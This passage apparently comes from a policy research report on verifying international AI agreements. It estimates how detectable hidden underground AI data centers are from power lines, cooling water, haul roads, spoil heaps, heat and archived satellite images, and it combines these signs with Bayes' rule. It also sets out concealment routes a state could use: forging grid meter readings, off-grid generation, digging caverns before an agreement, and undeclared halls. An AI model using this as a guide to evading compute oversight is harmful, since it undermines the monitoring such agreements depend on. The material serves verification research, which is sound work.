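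Under the five-times rule, the two larger reference clusters look very hard to mask. Based on the total power calculated above, the 10 MW cluster needs a host that averages 58 to 70 MW. The 150 MW cluster needs a host that averages 860 to 1,050 MW, which only a few giant smelters use, and the 1,000 MW cluster needs one that averages at least 5,750 MW, more than any ordinary factory uses.

### When the state controls the grid

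Parshall's results apply to a government searching its own country with meters it trusts, and they leave out power generated off the grid. A state hiding its own cluster could exploit both limits by changing the meter readings, recording the cluster as a smelter, or building a separate power plant. The count of fifty industrial sites would also differ in another country, and outsiders might have no reliable list of such sites.

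The power entering a substation equals the power leaving it plus losses, so anyone forging meter readings has to change them by matching amounts at several levels of the grid. An agreement could let inspectors install their own sealed meters at selected substations, which would make the method much more useful. But the state could still leave a substation off the list, and inspectors would again have to look for power lines.

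An outsider without access to meters can estimate a hidden site's power use by adding up the capacity of a region's power plants and subtracting the known uses. CIA economists tried this in the Urals while Reeves was tracing power lines, and Lowenhaupt recalls that managers doubted either method would give reliable results. The region had about 6,500 MW of generating capacity, so a 5% error would be 325 MW, more than the 150 MW cluster would draw. Tracing the lines to one plant avoids this problem, but only if the lines are visible. From outside the country, grid data would help somewhat in detecting a gigawatt cluster but hardly at all in detecting a 10 MW one.

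### Cooling water

Nearly all the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat. If the cluster sends this heat into a lake or the sea, the flow of water it needs is

Q = H ÷ (4.19 × ΔT)

where Q is in cubic meters per second, H is the heat in MW and ΔT is the rise in the water's temperature in degrees Celsius. The table uses a rise of 10°C, Lefdal's limit of 1.15 for total power, and water moving through a single pipe at 2 meters per second:

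| IT power | Heat | Water flow | Pipe diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 11.5 MW | 0.27 m³/s | 0.4 m |
| 150 MW | 173 MW | 4.1 m³/s | 1.6 m |
| 1,000 MW | 1,150 MW | 27 m³/s | 4.2 m |

The largest case needs as much water as a small river carries, and its builder would probably use several pipes or a tunnel. Along a pipeline, an analyst might see a trench, a pump house with its own power line, and construction at the shore. After construction, an intake below the surface may leave nothing visible. Lefdal needs less equipment than most sites because it lies partly below sea level and needs no high-capacity pumps to lift seawater, according to MacSurfer's *The abandoned mine that's being transformed into a datacenter*.

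Cooling towers use only about 2% as much water, because evaporation removes far more heat per liter, but they can produce clouds of steam. The steam mattered to the builders of the first Soviet plutonium plant. In 1945 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, wrote to the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, urging him to move the planned site to a lake so that it would not need cooling towers. Bukharin quotes the letter in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*. Opponents of the move worried that the lake would help enemy pilots find the plant. Kurchatov won the argument by replying that the area was full of lakes with similar shapes.

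A lake or fjord next to a suspicious tunnel is worth checking for an intake, but water works are poor evidence of what the tunnel is for. At Kumchang-ri, the dams and pipeline that seemed suitable for cooling a reactor stood beside empty tunnels. The lack of a pipeline is also weak evidence against a data center, because a cluster with dry coolers needs hardly any water once its cooling pipes are full.

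### Haul roads and permanent access

Trucks carrying rock and trailers carrying transformers need different roads. These are typical values:

| | Rock truck | Trailer with a large transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Load | About 27 tonnes | 50 tonnes for a 30 MW unit, 200 to 300 for a 300 MW unit |
| Road width | 9 to 10 m, so that two can pass | 5 to 6 m, with other traffic stopped |
| Steepest practical slope | About 10% | About 6% without extra tractors |
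| Turning radius | 10 to 15 m | 25 to 40 m |
| Trips | Up to hundreds a day | A handful in total |

An analyst is unlikely to see a transformer being moved, because the trip may take only a day or two. The preparations take longer, because crews may have to widen bends, strengthen bridges and level an area for unloading. A builder can reduce this work by using smaller transformers. The 150 MW case needs six or seven of Lefdal's 30 MW units, plus a spare, and each is light enough for many ordinary main roads. The 1,000 MW case would need about 40, so its builder would probably prefer fewer, heavier ones.

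The road inside the mountain also has to be wide enough for delivery vehicles. Lefdal's spiral road is 14 meters wide, and iGuRu reports that trailers can take containers straight into the halls. A narrower tunnel would need passing places and a turning hall, which would add to the rock that crews have to remove.

A haul road usually runs from the portal to a spoil heap, crusher or loading point. It is wide, unpaved and dusty, and is no longer needed once digging stops. Grass may cover it within a few years in a wet climate, but it can stay visible for decades in a desert. The permanent road connects the portal to the public road network. It is often narrower but has a hard surface, drains and a gate. Builders may convert a haul road into the permanent road, so paving can be a sign that a site is moving from digging to fitting out, as CSIS concluded at Pickaxe Mountain. In a snowy region,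 regular plowing on the road to a supposedly abandoned tunnel would be a sign that people still use the tunnel.

Analysts have used roads to locate buried sites, as at Pickaxe Mountain, but have also drawn wrong conclusions from them, as at Kumchang-ri. There seems to be no public case of outsiders finding a buried site from a power line alone.

The table gives rough estimates of when each trace would appear at a newly dug site and how long it would last:

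| Trace | When it appears | How long it lasts | Innocent uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haul road | Before the main dig | The dig, then years to decades as a scar | Quarrying, logging, dam building |
| Permanent access road | Early, with paving during fitting out | As long as people use the site | Road tunnel, mine, military depot |
| Widened bends and stronger bridges | Weeks or months before the transformers arrive | Decades | Wind turbines, factory machinery |
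| Overhead line and cleared strip | In the last year or two before the computers start | As long as the site runs, then years as a scar | Mine, town, hydropower station |
| Open-air substation | With the line | As long as the site runs | Factory, railway, wind farm |
| Trench for a buried cable | In the last year or two before the computers start | A few growing seasons | Water, gas or telephone lines |
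| New equipment at an existing substation | With the new line or cable | Decades | Any large new customer, grid repairs |
| Gas turbines and fuel supply | Months before the computers start | As long as the site generates power | Public power plant, mine, oil field |
| Water intake and pipeline | During fitting out | A few years for the trench, longer for a pump house | Town water, irrigation, fish farm |

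## What studies of hidden AI clusters conclude about detection

Researchers can recognize large AI data centers above ground, but nobody has publicly tested whether an outsider could find one inside rock. The studies of hidden clusters rely on chip counts, judgment and experiments with visible buildings. None measured how much rock a hidden cluster would displace or how often analysts would notice the digging.

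### Tests on data centers above ground

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Clymer's 2025 software for spotting data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below 10 MW (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

The study does not give the total sample size, so the perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret. If the sample had ten large sites, software that recognizes only 74% of such sites would still have a one in twenty chance of getting all ten right. With 50 large sites, software would need to recognize 94% of such sites to have the same chance of a perfect score. The study also gives no rate of false alarms, which matters more in a search. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so software that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 5,900 false alarms.

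A detection limit near 10 MW makes physical sense because cooling towers and large water-cooled plants only become economical at about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000 m² building looks odd. A 1 MW cluster can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 100 kW cluster fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

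Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW limit comes from a single analysis by Clymer, so Parshall's use of their figure adds no independent support.

The Federation of American Scientists tested whether images can check a company's claims about a known site. The Emirati company Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the outline of the site and the start of a road, so the claim was accurate. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame did not seem close to complete until August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

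An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, showed only two fenced construction yards and some storage units. An analyst who saw it then would have had no reason to suspect a data center.

The study also covered Colossus in Memphis, where estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding undiscovered data centers, and that automated detection is still mostly conceptual. This doesn't necessarily contradict Clymer's result, because software can do well on a small sample and still be useless for searching a whole country.

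Koopmanschap and Barten credit Epoch AI's survey, a careful public search, with locating the sites that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* dates that share to late 2025. By December 2026, the estimate had risen to 46% of computing capacity. This quick rise suggests that much of the missing capacity was in ordinary data centers that the researchers had not yet surveyed.

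Neither percentage is a detection rate, because Epoch AI could count secret sites only as part of the capacity it could not locate. It also focuses on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it warns that it may miss obscure sites and many sites smaller than 100 MW.

### Why burial changes the problem

Clymer's software was used on visible buildings, but a buried cluster has no roof or visible floor area to compare with its cooling equipment. A row of cooling towers might look even stranger beside a tunnel entrance than beside a small building, but only a handful of underground data centers exist, too few to train software or measure its errors.

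Construction images also reveal less about an underground site than a surface one. At a surface site, an analyst can photograph the foundations before the roof goes on and may be able to estimate how many rows of racks will fit. A tunnel has a roof from the start, so the analyst sees only the rock that comes out. Researchers such as Epoch AI would have no company announcements, and probably no news stories, to lead them to a secret project.

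Heat is harder to hide. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because the chips give off so much heat. The sharpest commercial infrared satellite, SatVu's HotSat-2, launched in March 2026 and has a resolution of 3.5 meters. It could help find a hot exhaust shaft or a bank of dry coolers, but rock would hide the warm walls and roof that make a surface building stand out.

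If the cluster sends its heat into water, the result depends on how fast the water moves. Teague and colleagues estimated the warming from underwater data centers, and their method also gives a rough answer for a cavern beside a lake or fjord:

ΔT = H ÷ (4.18 × v × w × d)

Here H is the heat in MW, v the current in meters per second, w the width of the heated area in meters and d the depth in meters over which the water mixes. For 150 MW spread across 300 meters of nearly still water, with a current of 0.005 meters per second, the water warms by about 0.7°C if it mixes to a depth of 35 meters. In summer, when only the top 10 meters mix, it warms by 2.4°C. But with a current of 0.17 meters per second, even 200 MW in the densest layout studied would warm the water by only about 0.3°C, which is within the natural variation in sea temperature. Heat is therefore much easier to detect in a calm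 lake than off a coast with strong currents.

### How hard researchers think concealment would be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. A site of that size using H100s would need 15 to 150 MW and, if built in a new cavern, the removal of 58,500 to 585,000 m³ of rock under the working values. They did not calculate rock volumes themselves, and they say active concealment has not been studied enough. They also did not estimate the chance that such a site would stay hidden, and their conclusion would hold even if that chance were only a few percent.

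Koopmanschap and Barten also tried to put an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster by counting chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company. Another 1.12 million were in China, and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If these were all H100s in one place, they would need 1,500 MW, so the chip count alone doesn't rule out even the largest reference case. But there is no evidence that one owner has them all.

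Estimates of how much compute a secret project might have are also rough. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, which concerns a scenario for limiting AI development, cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for detection. Providing that much compute with B300s would take about 1,300 MW of power and more than 5 million m³ of new caverns, though the project could split the chips between many sites or use ordinary buildings.

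Teague and colleagues judge that an underground cluster is a more likely way to evade an agreement than an underwater one, partly because technicians can reach an underground cluster for repairs. Underwater clusters also need pressure-resistant hulls, which come from a few known shipyards, and power cables, which are laid by a world fleet of roughly 60 cable ships. Analysts can watch the shipyards and track the ships.

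The argument about repairs is convincing, but the comparison of construction is weaker because the study made no estimates about digging. By the study's figures, a 150 MW cluster needs about 75 underwater capsules. A new cavern for a cluster of that size would require removing about 58,500 truckloads of rock, which may well be harder to hide than transporting 75 large capsules. The ranking is more plausible for an existing mine, where most of the rock is already gone.

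Scher and Thiergart list geophysical sensing among the ways to look for underground construction and note that governments already use it. The sensors pick up ground vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions, but they warn that these readings may not distinguish a data center from other underground works. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the sensors have to be near the suspected site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are unsuitable for searching a whole country. Vibration dampers could also weaken the signal.

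Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, partly because fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips. AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centers' power use when they wrote, so a search for data centers would mostly find ones used for other work. But they also recommend monitoring construction.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is more pessimistic about detecting smaller projects. It argues that AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few chips.

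| Study | Main evidence | Evidence about excavation |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer | Software test on satellite images | None |
| Federation of American Scientists | Images of two known surface sites | Dates of ground clearing, but no volumes |
| Epoch AI | Survey based on news, permits and images | Dates of land clearing, but no volumes |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Clymer's test, chip counts, equipment designs and judgment | None |
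| Teague and colleagues | Calculations of heat and sound from underwater sites | None; the comparison with underground sites is a judgment |
| Scher and Thiergart | Literature review and discussions with experts | None; they list sensing methods and judge their usefulness |

### How several weak signs add up

An analyst will rarely have one decisive sign, so the practical question is how much several weaker ones are worth together. Suppose that a country has 1,000 ordinary underground excavations, such as road tunnels, mines and military shelters, and exactly one hidden data center. Suppose also that the signatures appear at these rates, all of which are invented for illustration:

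| Signature | At the hidden site | At ordinary sites | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large spoil heap | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Heavy truck traffic | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Wide new haul road | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Power supply too large for the stated project | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Steady heat after digging ends | 50% | 1% | 50 |

Bayes' rule says how to update a probability when new evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × ratio

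If one hidden data center is among 1,000 ordinary sites, the odds that any given site is the hidden one are 1 to 1,000. Large spoil heaps are four times as common at hidden data centers as at ordinary sites, so finding one raises the odds to 4 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.4%. The probability stays low because 200 of the ordinary sites also have large spoil heaps.

Multiplying all the ratios would be valid only if the signatures were independent evidence. The three signs of digging would then give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and all five signatures would give 96,000. The odds would be 96 to 1, so the analyst would be 99% sure of having found the data center.

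That calculation is wrong because the heap, the trucks and the road all have the same cause, which is that a lot of rock is coming out. An ordinary mine with a large heap almost always has trucks and a haul road as well. The correct ratio for each additional signature is

P(new signature | earlier signatures, hidden site) ÷ P(new signature | earlier signatures, ordinary site)

If a spoil heap, trucks and a road appear together at 72% of hidden sites and 18% of ordinary ones, their combined likelihood ratio is 4. The heap alone has the same ratio, so also seeing the trucks and the road adds no evidence that a site is hidden.

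The power supply and the heat overlap too, since an underground factory with a large power supply would also give off heat. Suppose that, among sites with an oversized supply, steady heat appears at 80% of hidden data centers and 40% of the others. Heat then adds a factor of 2 instead of 50. If the power supply is unrelated to the amount of digging, the results are:

| Signatures required | Ordinary sites flagged | Chance of flagging the hidden site | Chance that a flagged site is the hidden one | Same, if wrongly treated as independent |
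|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoil heap | 200 | 80% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| All three signs of digging | 180 | 72% | 0.4% | 6% |
| Digging and power supply | 3.6 | 43% | 11% | 66% |
| Digging, power supply and heat | 1.4 | 35% | 19% | 99% |

The result depends heavily on the number of ordinary excavations. With 100 instead of 1,000, a site with all five signatures would have a 71% chance of being the data center. With 10,000, the chance would be 2.3%. It would also be 2.3% with 1,000 ordinary excavations if there were only a 10% chance that the country had a hidden data center.

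A 19% chance is far too low to justify an accusation but could easily justify a visit, since on average fewer than two sites would have all five signatures. Baker and colleagues similarly expect satellite images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. But requiring all five signatures would miss the hidden site about two times in three. Inspectors who could visit about 20 sites would do better to check every excavation with an oversized power supply, which would give them a 60% chance of visiting the hidden site.

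Different measurements can also have the same cause. If an analyst overestimates the volume of a heap, the site will look large and will also fail a mass balance check, but both results come from one error, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. A tip from a worker who has seen the computers would be much more independent of the images than a tip from a neighbor who has only noticed the trucks, which the images already show.

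### Digging before an agreement

A state that expects an agreement on AI could dig before anyone starts looking. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the agreement begins. That search would mainly look for clusters completed before then.

Teague and colleagues warn that underwater cables laid before monitoring begins would leave no distinguishing signature. A cavern dug in advance would still leave a portal, a road and usually some spoil, but analysts couldn't tell from old spoil what the cavern now holds. The builder would have to start roughly two to four years ahead to finish a 10 or 150 MW cluster in time. If the state had finished only the digging when the agreement began, it would still have to line the halls and install the equipment, and analysts could watch for deliveries over the next year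 or more.

Archived images can recover part of the missing history. The Federation of American Scientists notes that older images are easier for the public to obtain than new ones. A builder also cannot hide a heap that a satellite has already photographed. Sentinel-2 has recorded most land every few days for years. The heap in the 10 MW case would cover about 58 of its pixels, enough to show when bare ground appeared if the surroundings are green and the sky is often clear. The heap in the 150 MW case would cover almost 900 pixels, so an analyst could also follow its outline as it grew.

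Satellites take sharp images of remote places much less often. If a satellite took one sharp image of a site each year, a four-month dig would have only a one-in-three chance of appearing in progress, while a 15-month dig would appear at least once. The gaps between images can be longer, and one at Fordow lasted more than four years.

The volume of excavated rock is harder to estimate from archived images than the dates of excavation, because the archive may contain only single images taken from nearly overhead. Rock piled up and removed between two images would not appear in either. If crews widened an old mine and used the excavated rock inside it, the archive might show no sign of the work.

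An archive of images is easier to use with a list of known sites. An agreement could require each state to declare its large underground spaces when it joins, and analysts could then search old images for portals and heaps that do not match any declared site. This would not reveal an extra hall behind a declared entrance. For data centers, Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing design information verification from nuclear inspections. Inspectors check a facility against its declared design, partly to make sure it has no hidden rooms. To check a cavern, they would have to go inside and measure the halls.
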